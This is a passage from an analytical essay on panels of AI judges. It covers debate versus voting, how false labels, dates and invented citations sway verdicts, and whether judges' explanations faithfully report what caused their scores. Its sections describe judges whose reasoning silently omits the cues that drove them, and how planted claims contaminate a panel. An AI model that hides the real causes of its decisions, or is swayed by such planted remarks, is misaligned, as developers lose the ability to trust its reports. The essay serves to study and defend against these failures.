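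But debate does not always erase disagreement. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different developers answered 1,754 questions and debated for two rounds. Afterwards, they still split two to one on 39.1% of the questions. So much disagreement may have survived because the models were answering questions instead of judging work, or because one had instructions to resist conformity.

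### Why a single sound vote stopped mattering

A developer who tries to repair a panel by replacing one judge's vote with a test result can change the panel's verdict only if the vote is as close as possible.

In a panel of seven judges who each vote "correct" or "incorrect", the verdict needs at least four votes. Replacing one vote changes the count by at most one, so it can change the verdict only if the original vote was 4–3. In that case, reversing any one of the four majority votes does change the verdict. In a 5–2 vote, one replacement leaves the majority with at least four votes, so the verdict stands. The same argument works for any odd number of judges, where one replacement can change the verdict only if the majority leads by a single vote.

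*Unanimity Without Persuasion* measured the effect by replacing each of the seven judges' votes in turn with an automated vote, based on whether the code passed a fixed fifth of the tests. This was done for all 291 programs, for a total of 2,037 replacements. Before the debate, ten programs had a 4–3 vote. Only replacing one of the four majority votes on these programs could change a verdict, so at most 40 replacements could have done so. Eight did, and all eight were corrections, from two programs on which the tests contradicted the majority. After each round of debate, no replacement changed a verdict. Two programs still had a 4–3 vote after round 1, but the tests agreed with the majority on both. After round 2, no program had a 4–3 vote, so even a perfect test could not have changed a verdict this way.

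The benefit was only two programs out of 291 to begin with, though it might be larger on harder material. Among all 600 programs, 98 had a 4–3 blind vote, and the majority was right on only 65.3% of these, compared with 85.5% of the others. Replacing one vote with the test raised accuracy on the 98 by an average of 5.8 points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.1 to 12.6, so this gain is uncertain too.

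A system can also let a test overrule the panel, whatever the margin. But the test in this experiment covered only part of the code's behaviour and could miss bugs. When the experimenter let it overrule any verdict after the debate, it corrected one verdict and made two correct ones wrong. When it could overrule only 4–3 votes before the debate, both of its changes were corrections. A system that uses a test to settle close votes should therefore apply it to the blind votes, before the judges debate.

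In He and colleagues' debates, it was hard to tell when to overrule a two-to-one majority. The lone dissenter was right in 25.5% of these splits, so always siding with the dissenter would usually give the wrong answer. A language model that read the whole debate and decided when to side with the dissenter was right in only 42.7% of the cases where it did so, and it lowered overall accuracy by 1.37 points. A small statistical classifier did better, using 22 features of the debate, such as how often each side had changed its position. Of its reversals that changed whether the answer was right, 81.2% corrected a wrong answer. He and colleagues chose its threshold for each dataset to maximise the gain, so it may do less well on new questions.

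### When exchange helps

Debate could fix a weakness of voting. If only one of seven judges notices that a program fails on an empty list, that judge loses the vote six to one. In a debate, it can tell the others, who can then check the claim and correct their verdicts.

Several experiments have found that models do better when they exchange feedback or debate. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), pairs of models gave each other feedback once before answering again. They were more accurate than single models in 19 of 21 settings, with an average improvement of 7.05%. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes ChatEval, in which judges with different roles debate the quality of a response. Its verdicts correlated with human judgments roughly 10% to 16% better than those of a single judge.

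These comparisons with single models don't show whether discussion was necessary, because a vote among the same models without it might have done as well. He and colleagues report that *Debate or Vote* (2025) tested this and found that debate and independent answers had about the same accuracy when the final answers were combined in the same way. This would fit the experiment with the seven code judges, where the average judge improved but the panel's vote barely did.

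Debate can also make judges less consistent. Feng and colleagues tried the ChatEval design with several copies of one small model and checked whether verdicts reversed, as they should, when two answers swapped places. On easier comparisons, debate raised the share of verdicts that failed to reverse from 12.9% to 33.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 18.0% to 26.1% for Qwen3-30B. On harder comparisons, the share rose for Qwen3-4B but fell from 64.9% to 51.8% for Qwen3-30B. Panels of different models that voted without discussion were slightly more consistent than their best member. The test measured consistency rather than accuracy, so it does not directly contradict ChatEval's better agreement with people.

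Copies of one model may have too little new information to exchange in a debate. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a text supported a claim, one as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as a subject expert. Their errors were so similar that, by the formula above, the three were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.4 independent judges, depending on the dataset. Second-round arguments were also typically very close to first-round ones on a measure of similarity in meaning.

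Across six datasets, Ji's panel scored from 4.4 points lower to 8.5 points higher than a single GPT-5 mini. These differences don't isolate the effect of debate, because the single judge was a different model from the panel's. On the dataset with the largest gain, the panel scored 1.3 points lower than a single reasoning model. In a fairer comparison on one dataset, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when its members could read the earlier discussion and 78.8% when they could not.

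In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mixture of models makes discussion more useful. Their judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending a true claim about science or technology and the other a false one. The judges then discussed the claims among themselves. The experimenters had instructed about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic, so accuracy started close to 50%.

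| Panel of seven | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| A mixture of five models | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The gain for mixed panels was statistically significant, but the loss for panels of copies was not. In panels of copies, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion tended to move them toward the right answer.

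I think this is the best evidence here that discussion can help a panel of judges, but the judges in mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the mixture of models may not have caused all of the gain. The planted beliefs also gave the judges something to disagree about, whereas Kohli found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes on their own. Discussion cannot correct a mistake that every judge shares.

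Discussion is also more likely to help when some participants know something the others don't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) studied debaters who could read a text hidden from the judge, and found that the judge answered correctly more often when the debaters were more persuasive. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues note that debates do not consistently beat a judge's direct answer when the judge can see everything the debaters can. This is usually the case in a panel, where all the members read the same work.

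Requiring judges to agree can make them less accurate. When Carro and colleagues made panels of three copies reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even when two of the three judges had started with the true belief, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Discussion didn't help people either. Reading the debate raised the accuracy of those in discussion groups from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after they discussed it, their accuracy was 62.2%. But the best way to combine verdicts may depend on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), which tested models on question answering, found that consensus improved results by 2.8% on tasks that mainly require knowledge, while voting improved them by 13.2% on tasks that require reasoning.

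## Whether judges' explanations of their scores can be trusted

Judges in a debate read one another's explanations before they vote again, and developers often read them to find out why a panel gave a particular score. But a judge can write a sensible explanation for a score that had a different cause, so the explanation may not show that an unverified claim or a misleading label changed the score.

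### Plausible, accurate and faithful

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, accurate if its statements about the work are true, and faithful if it names what caused the score.

Suppose a judge compares two answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A is short, and answer B is longer and includes an example. A note dates A to 2025 and B to 1950, and the judge picks A, saying it is "clear and concise". When a developer swaps the dates, the judge picks B, saying it "gives a helpful example". Both explanations describe the answers accurately, but the judge never mentions the dates, which were all that changed. Two answers usually differ in so many ways that a judge can find a real advantage in either one.

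A faithful explanation can still be implausible or inaccurate. "I chose A because it is newer" might be faithful, although few readers would find it a good reason. If a judge lowers a score because of an error it imagined, an explanation that cites the error is faithful but inaccurate.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* points out that models' explanations are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind the decision. Asking another judge to check the explanation may not help. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges read explanations by 20 models of why a request had failed. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, but these ratings were barely related to how faithful the explanations were. Given one faithful and one unfaithful explanation, a judge would rate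 the faithful one higher only 54% to 56% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance.

### False dates and authors

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran a test like the one with the two dates. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better response in 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of factual questions with plain-language answers, and in 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They labelled each response with an invented sentence, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", and then swapped the labels. Other labels attributed the response to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, although people had written all of the responses.

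The table shows how often the judge chose the first response with each of the two labels. The second response always had the other label.

| Judge | Dataset | Labels | Chosen with the first label | Chosen with the second label | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | 2025, 1950 | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| GPT-4o | LitBench | 2025, 1950 | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ELI5 | 2025, 1950 | 58% | 42% | 16 |
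| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LitBench | 2025, 1950 | 77% | 73% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | Expert, unknown | 62% | 44% | 18 |
| GPT-4o | LitBench | Human, language model | 78% | 62% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LitBench | Human, language model | 83% | 61% | 22 |

With only 100 pairs per comparison, a shift of 4 points could easily be chance, but the larger shifts are hard to explain that way. None of the judges' 3,400 explanations mentioned a label. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

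In this experiment, Marioriyad and colleagues measure the verdict shift rate and the cue acknowledgment rate. For example, suppose a judge compares ten pairs of answers, once with the date 2025 on the first answer and 1950 on the second, and once with the dates swapped.

| Number of pairs | Choice when the first answer is dated 2025 | Choice when the first answer is dated 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | First | First |
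| 2 | Second | Second |
| 4 | First | Second |
| 1 | Second | First |

The verdict flips on the five pairs in the last two rows, so the verdict shift rate is 50%. The judge also writes 20 explanations, two for each pair. If one of them mentions the date, the cue acknowledgment rate is 5%.

On each of the five pairs that flipped, at least one of the two verdicts must differ from the one the judge would have given without dates. A faithful judge would therefore mention the date in at least five of its 20 explanations, or 25%. It would not need to mention the date every time, because the date made no difference to the other five pairs.

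*The Silent Judge* defines the verdict shift rate as the share of flips, as in this example, but its figures are the difference between the two rates at which the judge chose the first response. In the example, the judge chose it seven times with the date 2025 and four times with 1950, a difference of 30 points. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this calculation, so GPT-4o's shift of 30 points on ELI5 could come from anywhere between 30 and 86 flips in 100 pairs. Even with 30 flips, a faithful judge would have mentioned the date in at least 15% of its explanations.

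### Six judges and more kinds of label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the LitBench results for three kinds of label. A positive shift means the judge favoured stories labelled "new" over "old", "educated" over "uneducated", or "human" over "language model".

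| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned | Author: shift | Author: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% | 7 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% | 25 | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% | 25 | 0% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% | 11 | 0% |

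Claude-3-Haiku's choice of story depended heavily on the date, but its explanations never mentioned a date. Qwen3-235B mentioned education in 13% of its explanations, more often than the other judges did, but a faithful judge with the same 74-point shift would have mentioned it in at least 37%.

Judges mentioned labels more often on the factual questions, in 10% of explanations on average compared with 2% for the stories. Nearly all of that difference came from two judges. On ELI5, Qwen mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations and Gemma in 46%, while the other four never did. For education, the figures were 76% for Qwen, 58% for Gemma and at most 7% for the others. Judges may mention the date more on factual questions because being up to date is an acceptable reason to prefer a factual answer but an odd reason to prefer a story. Although Qwen and Gemma often mentioned the date on ELI5,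 it still shifted Qwen's choices by 32 points and Gemma's by 37.

GPT-4o's date shifts are identical in both papers, so the second probably reuses the first one's results instead of confirming them. All of these judges are also fairly old, but newer ones still react to some irrelevant remarks. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested the effect of claiming that most people preferred the worse of two responses. Beyond the changes expected by chance, the claim changed 15 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3 for GPT-4o. For five judges from 2026, the figure ranged from 1 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 6 for Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B. This suggests that newer judges are not clearly harder to sway than GPT-4o, but it doesn't show whether their explanations are more likely to acknowledge the influence.

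A label may also affect an explanation without changing the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open judges pairs of paraphrases with the same content, and falsely labelled one of each pair as the output of an older summarisation program. They reported that even when the verdict was the same as without labels, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, the two explanations would then be nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe for the same verdict on the same texts. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably, so the size of the effect remains unclear.

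### Whether silence proves unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation is not necessarily unfaithful because it leaves out a cue. They studied chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, in models that answered multiple-choice questions. A hint in the prompt pointed to an answer that the model had not chosen on its own. The hint was either the opinion of a "Stanford professor", a line of metadata, or black squares that marked the suggested option. When the hint changed the answer of one of their three small models, the reasoning did not mention it at least 80% of the time.

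Zaman and Srivastava accept this result but dispute what it means. A model performs a huge number of operations, many in parallel, and a few sentences can't describe them all. Reasoning that leaves out the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. They support this argument with several tests of whether the written reasoning contributed to the answer.

In one test, three dots replaced reasoning that had not mentioned the hint. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for the two larger models tested. Another test trained the model to forget individual steps of its reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting a step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the test was possible.

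They also divided the hint's influence into a direct part and a part that passes through the reasoning. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a 10% probability without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 25%, the direct effect is 15 points. If leaving out the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 10% to 30%, the indirect effect is 20 points. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. So the reasoning passed on some of the hint's influence, even though it did not mention the hint.

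Finally, Zaman and Srivastava had each model write 128 answers to the same question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group of answers would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% in groups of 16, while for the two small Llama models it stayed below 50%. They argue that the hint was part of the model's reasoning but that the model often left it out for lack of space.

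This last test is weaker than it looks, because the chance of finding at least one mention always rises with the number of answers, unless the model never mentions the hint or always does. If each answer had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 answers would contain at least one mention about 89% of the time, but a developer who read only one explanation would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For the metadata and the black squares, more answers made little difference in the small models, which by Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning suggests real unfaithfulness.

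The other tests show that reasoning can matter without naming the hint. But they measure whether the reasoning contributed to the answer, not whether it names what caused the answer. For example, a judge might read that an expert wrote response A, look for strengths in A, find three and choose A because of them. Those strengths contributed to the verdict, but the judge would have looked for strengths in B if B had carried the label. Zaman and Srivastava could fairly call this reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful, but a developer who reads it would still not learn that the label decided the outcome.

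The objection also applies less well to the experiments with false labels, where the prompt asked for the chosen response first and then a brief reason. A model writes its output in order, so a reason written after the verdict can't have contributed to it, although the judge may have reasoned privately beforehand. But the prompt asked for only a brief reason, which left little room for a full account, so a single omission is weak evidence that a judge was hiding something or inventing its reasons.

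A label may have affected a judge's score even if the judge's explanation doesn't mention it. Claude-3-Haiku never mentioned a date in its reasons, yet its choice of story shifted by 71 points. A developer can't rely on such explanations to rule out contamination, whether they are unfaithful or merely incomplete.

### Cues that a judge mentions but does not use

Explanations can also mislead by citing a factor that has little overall effect on the verdicts. On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma-3-27B in 25%, but Marioriyad and colleagues found shifts of only −3 and 0 points. The ethnicity labels could still have affected individual verdicts if some flips cancelled out. But a reader who relied on the explanations would greatly overestimate the overall effect of ethnicity.

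A model may even mention a detail only to deny that it mattered. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), models made hiring and loan decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographic details more often than other models did, and in some loan decisions it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a remark shouldn't be counted as an admission of bias, but it doesn't prove that the details had no effect on the decision either.

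There are four possible combinations of influence and mention:

| | The explanation mentions the cue | The explanation omits the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The cue changed the verdict | The judge reports a real influence | The judge leaves out a real influence |
| The cue did not change the verdict | The judge reports an influence that was not there | The judge has no influence to report |

The cue acknowledgment rate alone can't distinguish these cases. A judge that mentioned every label would score 100%, even if most labels had no effect on it. Judges are also often right not to mention a cue, as when they ignore hidden instructions.

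It can also be hard to decide what counts as a mention. Zaman and Srivastava used a model to detect mentions of the hint. It agreed with people 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) used a stricter definition, which required a model to state that it would act on a preference mentioned in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna found more of these statements than Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the same reasoning, for every model tested. A difference in acknowledgment rates between two experiments may therefore come from how the experimenters counted.

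### Training models to report influences

If models fail to report what influenced their answers because nobody trained them to, training might help. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried this with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). The models answered each question with and without an added word or remark, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". If the answer changed, the addition had influenced it. The model then explained its answer, and training rewarded it for mentioning an addition that had changed the answer or leaving out one that had not.

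Before training, whether an addition changed a model's answer had almost no correlation with whether the model mentioned it. For remarks about other people's opinions, training raised this correlation to 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. Because the test used equal numbers of influential and harmless additions, a correlation of 0.66 could mean that the model mentioned 83% of the influential ones and 17% of the harmless ones. The trained models also did well on new sets of questions.

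These results are promising, but they come from two small models that answered questions instead of judging work. Training on one kind of addition hardly helped with the other. Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions after training on random words, and Qwen showed no such transfer. A judge trained to mention false dates might therefore still fail to mention a claim made by another judge. The paper also lists the same two scores, 0.66 and 0.61, for a different method that only taught models to detect influences, so some of the figures may be mistaken.

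Cheah and colleagues also determined which additions were influential before training and did not update this as the models changed, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in the answers instead of more faithful explanations. Even perfect reporting would not make a judge less biased and would only show the developer which scores to distrust.

### What explanations are still good for

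A judge's explanation can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the judge reached its score. If a judge reports that a program fails on an empty list, the developer can check by running it on one. If the program fails, the defect is real, even if a misleading label prompted the judge to look for it. The developer should then test the competing program the same way, because a biased judge may report a defect in one program and overlook the same defect in the other.

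Judges who give checkable reasons may also reach better verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates and had the option to explain their decisions. In one case about a diamond necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. The judges who cited evidence may just have been more careful, and across the experiment, no type of reason protected judges from bias.

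Developers can also compare a judge's reasoning with its verdict. In most of the harmful flips by the two Claude judges that Brown and colleagues tested, the reasoning contradicted the verdict, so a reader could have caught these flips without knowing about the false note. This check would not work for a judge that invents evidence to support the note, because its reasoning and verdict would agree.

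A developer can test some explanations. If a judge writes that an answer lost a point because it cited no source, the developer can add a suitable source and have the judge score the answer again. If the score stays the same, the missing source probably didn't lower it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same idea to judges that look for the faulty step in a record of a model's work. It moves a superficial cue to another step, leaves the error where it is, and checks whether the judge's answer moves with the cue. It also checks whether accuracy falls, because a judge can depend on a cue without following it to its new place.

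## Procedures that reduce contamination

A developer can test a judge's explanation by changing the work and asking for a new score, but doing this for every score would take too long. It is easier to build a grading system in which unchecked remarks seldom reach a judge and have a limited effect when they do. The system can limit their influence when it writes the prompt, before the judges exchange remarks, and when it combines their scores.

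### Keeping the input out

The most direct measure is to leave out everything the judge doesn't need, such as the name of the model that did the work, earlier scores, other judges' remarks and text from previous tasks. Text the judge never receives can't affect its score, so the developer doesn't have to find out how it would have affected each judge. Leaving it out also makes the prompt shorter and cheaper. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two other remedies for the effect of earlier scores and concluded that removing the scores was still the direct safeguard.

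*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compares medical trials with blinded and unblinded outcome assessors. For yes-or-no outcomes that depend on the assessor's opinion, trials with unblinded assessors gave odds ratios that were on average 0.64 times those of trials with blinded assessors (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, unblinded assessors would typically find a cut of 49%. In an analysis that mixed such outcomes with objective ones, the ratio was 1.01, so blinding made no detectable difference.

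Trials that blind their assessors may also be better run in other ways, so *The impact of blinding on trial results* gives more weight to three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessment within the same trials. These also suggest that unblinded assessors overstate benefits. Having an AI judge score the same answer once blind and once informed follows the same design. If blinding affects AI judges as it does human assessors, it matters most for qualities such as helpfulness and least for results that a program can measure.

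In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) built blind scoring into the PeerRank software. Twelve models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. The experimenters ran the scoring three times: with hidden names and shuffled answers, with visible names and shuffled answers, and with hidden names and a fixed order. The final ranking uses only the scores given with hidden names and shuffled answers, and excludes the scores models gave themselves.

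Visible names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. In the fixed order, the model whose answer always came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did with shuffled answers, while the largest drop for a model in a later position was 0.16 points. Each model kept the same position throughout, so part of these differences may come from the models themselves. Shuffling spreads any advantage of coming first over all the models, which is enough for a fair ranking, though an individual score can still be too high.

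On TruthfulQA, the scores models received from peers had a correlation of 0.90 with their real accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the scores they gave themselves. This is a good reason to leave out self-ratings. It doesn't show that hiding names improved the scores, because the test hid names throughout. Scoring the 420 questions took 9.4 hours in total, but more than half of that went into the two extra versions, which a developer would need only to measure the biases.

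Blinding can fail because a judge may recognise a model's style, or its own. Blinding lets the judge score an answer without reading what the peers said, but it can't repair an answer that they have already made worse. A system can strip the explanation from a multiple-choice answer and score only the choice, but it can't do this with a mathematical proof, where the explanation is what the judge has to score.

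### Recording verdicts before any exchange

Blinding also hides remarks that could help a judge. A designer who wants judges to read one another's remarks can first collect a blind verdict from each judge in a separate model call and store it where later steps can't change it. Guerra and colleagues suggest that judges rate an answer blind first and then report whether the interaction changes the rating.

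The stored verdicts preserve disagreements that a debate would probably erase. They also let the system revert to them if a remark later turns out to be false. Without them, the developer would have to run the judges again and might get different verdicts.

The system should store the blind verdict without showing it to the judge again, because a judge that reads its own notes can repeat its mistake. In Shu's experiment, however, showing judges their earlier descriptions of an image did not detectably change accuracy (−0.15 percentage points, 95% interval −1.48 to 1.25).

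This measure requires one extra call per judge whenever an exchange follows. It doesn't make the blind verdicts more accurate, so if a judge misses an error, its recorded verdict will reflect that. The developer should also decide in advance which of the two verdicts will count, to avoid the temptation to choose the more welcome one.

Factual checks, such as running a program on test inputs, should also come before any exchange of remarks, while there are still close votes that the results can settle. The system can then use the results to decide which remarks are worth passing on.

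### Checking a claim before passing it on

When the system checks a judge's claim, all the judges can use the result without having to trust a peer. For example, it can run a program that the judge says will crash, look up a disputed year in the original document, or compare a claim about the final answer with a verified reference answer.

The system should then pass on the evidence instead of the judge's opinion. For example, it should send the other judges "With an empty list as input, the program stopped with an error" rather than "Judge 3 found a serious bug", which adds an authority and a severity that nobody has checked. Even a confirmed defect may not matter much, for instance if the task guarantees that the list is never empty, so the judges still have to decide how many points to deduct.

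Giving a verified reference answer to the judges that Guerra and colleagues tested widened the average gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers from 1.59 to 3.30 points on a five-point scale. This was an easy test, however, because the correct answer was the same benchmark answer used as the reference. A judge would probably gain less when a correct answer is worded differently or only partly matches the reference.

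Checks take time and cover only some claims. A program can test for a crash but not for a condescending tone. Tests can also miss faults, and references can be wrong. If a system checks only criticisms, confirmed criticisms lower scores while false praise still raises them, so the system should also check important claims in the work's favour.

### Comparing a statement with the blind votes

If the system can't verify a claim directly, it can check whether the other judges' blind votes support it. Shu calls this panel-consensus verification. Before a judge reads a statement about an image, the system compares the statement with the majority of the other six judges' blind replies about the same detail. The judge sees the statement only if it matches the majority. Otherwise, the system discards it and keeps the judge's blind verdict.

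On VL-RewardBench, this blocked 84.9% of the invented wrong statements and rejected 4.9% of the genuine correct ones. The wrong statements then lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, down from 20.3.

The filter also rejected 15.1% of invented statements that were correct. This figure and the 84.9% add up to 100%, probably not by coincidence. The filter has no information about the image beyond the majority's position. If each question has one right and one wrong position, the filter therefore blocks a wrong statement when the majority is right and a correct one when the majority is wrong. Both figures would then mean that the majority was right 84.9% of the time.

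This may also explain why the procedure prevented more than 84.9% of the damage. If a random 15.1% of the wrong statements had got through, about 3 points of damage should have remained. But a wrong statement gets through only when most of the other judges already agree with it. The judge that reads it has probably made the same mistake, so the statement is unlikely to turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

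The filter preserves errors that the blind votes share. If five of the other six judges misread a chart in the same way, the system will pass on a statement that repeats the misreading and discard one that corrects it. This is a realistic risk, since Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimous and wrong. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a safeguard for factual claims. It estimates when judges are likely to miss the same errors, and when that risk is higher, it checks the claims the panel accepts against evidence.

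A lone judge who is right fares no better, because the filter sees only that it disagrees with the others. Suppose one of five judges finds a subtle defect that each of the other four would notice 20% of the time, independently. The chance that at least three of those four also report it is

4(0.2)³(0.8) + (0.2)⁴ ≈ 0.03

so the system would discard this true report about 97% of the time. For an obvious defect that each judge notices 90% of the time, the chance of support rises to about 95%, but then most judges don't need the report. The filter works well against false statements and badly for rare discoveries, which are one of the main reasons to let judges talk at all.

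A designer could instead prevent all of the damage by discarding every statement, so Shu's filter is better only if the statements it lets through are useful. With the filter, genuine peer statements raised accuracy by an estimated 1.91 points. But an earlier version of the analysis gave 1.34 points with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 3.04, so the benefit may be zero. The filter also needs a suitable question about each disputed detail and a blind answer from every judge. Shu did not test other panel sizes, or attackers who plant false statements with several judges at once.

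### Combining scores robustly

Even blind judges sometimes fail, so the way a system combines their scores matters. Suppose five judges give scores of 7, 7, 8, 6 and 1. The mean is 5.8, because the single low score pulls it down. The median, the middle score when sorted, is 7, and it would still be 7 if the lowest score were 5 or 0.

Now suppose all five judges read the same false claim and lower their scores by two points, to 5, 5, 6, 4 and 0 (assuming the scale stops at zero). The median falls from 7 to 5. Taking the median limits the effect of one strange score, but it doesn't correct a shift that all the judges share.

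Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, extend the median to judges that give several scores at once, for example for correctness, clarity and helpfulness. Their method, RoPoLL, treats each judge's scores as a point in space. It then finds the geometric median, the point y with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points:

geometric median = the y that minimises |y − y₁| + |y − y₂| + … + |y − yₙ|

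Here yᵢ is the point for judge i, and the bars denote straight-line distance. A judge whose point is already far from the others can't move the result much by moving even further away. If fewer than half of the judges are corrupted, they can't move the result arbitrarily far from the other judges' points. When each judge gives a single score, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

Taking the median for each quality separately can hide faults. Suppose three judges each find a problem with a different quality and give scores of (9, 9, 3), (9, 3, 9) and (3, 9, 9). The separate medians are (9, 9, 9), which suggests that the work has no problems. The geometric median is (7, 7, 7), which at least reflects the low scores.

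Acharya and colleagues tested RoPoLL with 13 open models on three datasets, after replacing up to half of the scores with corrupted ones. When the corruption mixed up scores across qualities, RoPoLL did about 19% better than the mean. When it added extreme random values, RoPoLL's error was orders of magnitude smaller than the mean's. But many of those values lay outside the scoring scale, so a simple range check would have caught them too. With ordinary random noise and no biased failures, the mean is the better choice.

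Genuine failures were usually rarer than in these tests. In one common failure, the system can't read a judge's output and records a zero. This affected an average of 0.6% of items on one dataset and 3.4% on another, although the smallest judge failed on 33% of the multilingual prompts. Recording unreadable output as missing would prevent these false zeros with almost no extra work.

RoPoLL therefore addresses a minority of judges that fail on their own, for instance by giving every answer a top score. It doesn't correct a false claim that moves the whole panel, because if every judge's point shifts by the same amount, so does the geometric median. Acharya and colleagues give a separate error bound for panels with correlated failures, but they note that their analysis doesn't directly cover judges that debate or read one another's scores. Robust methods can also discount a judge who is right.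 If only the judge that gave a 1 noticed that a program deletes the user's files, the mean of 5.8 is too high, and the median of 7 is even further from the correct score.

### Telling judges to ignore a remark

If a remark has to stay in the prompt, the developer can tell the judge to disregard it. This instruction takes only a sentence or two, but the results vary widely.

Kapetanovic and colleagues warned GPT-4.1 that earlier scores and attempt numbers "MUST NOT influence your judgment", but the warning did not help on the one summary they tested. The note with the earlier score lowered the new score by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. With the warning, however, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points. The warning used 6% more tokens (the units of text that developers pay for), and the reasoning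 used 18% more.

The warning worked better on the marketing messages. Of the messages that GPT-4.1 judged correctly without a label, it switched to a made-up wrong label on 4.3% with the warning, down from 10.2%. On messages that the old classifier had actually mislabeled, the warned judge corrected 29.7% when it saw no label and 22.5% when it saw the wrong one, so the label still did harm, though less than without the warning.

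Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, found larger benefits with newer judges. They tested each of several biases on 500 pairs of answers. In the authority test, wrong answers came with invented citations and references to institutions. In the majority test, the prompt contained claims about what most people preferred. The judges gave verdicts without a warning, with a warning that described the bias, or with a self-review, in which the judge looked for signs of bias in its first verdict and then decided again. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

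| Judge | Test | No warning | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Authority | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Majority | 95.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Majority | 88.4% | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Majority | 90.2% | 95.8% | 96.2% |

The strong authority results came from a test that favoured the warning. Only the wrong answers had citations, so a judge that always rejected the answer with citations would have scored 100%. The warning may have helped judges weigh citations properly, or it may have made them suspicious of all citations. A fairer test would include correct answers with genuine sources, so that too much suspicion would lower accuracy.

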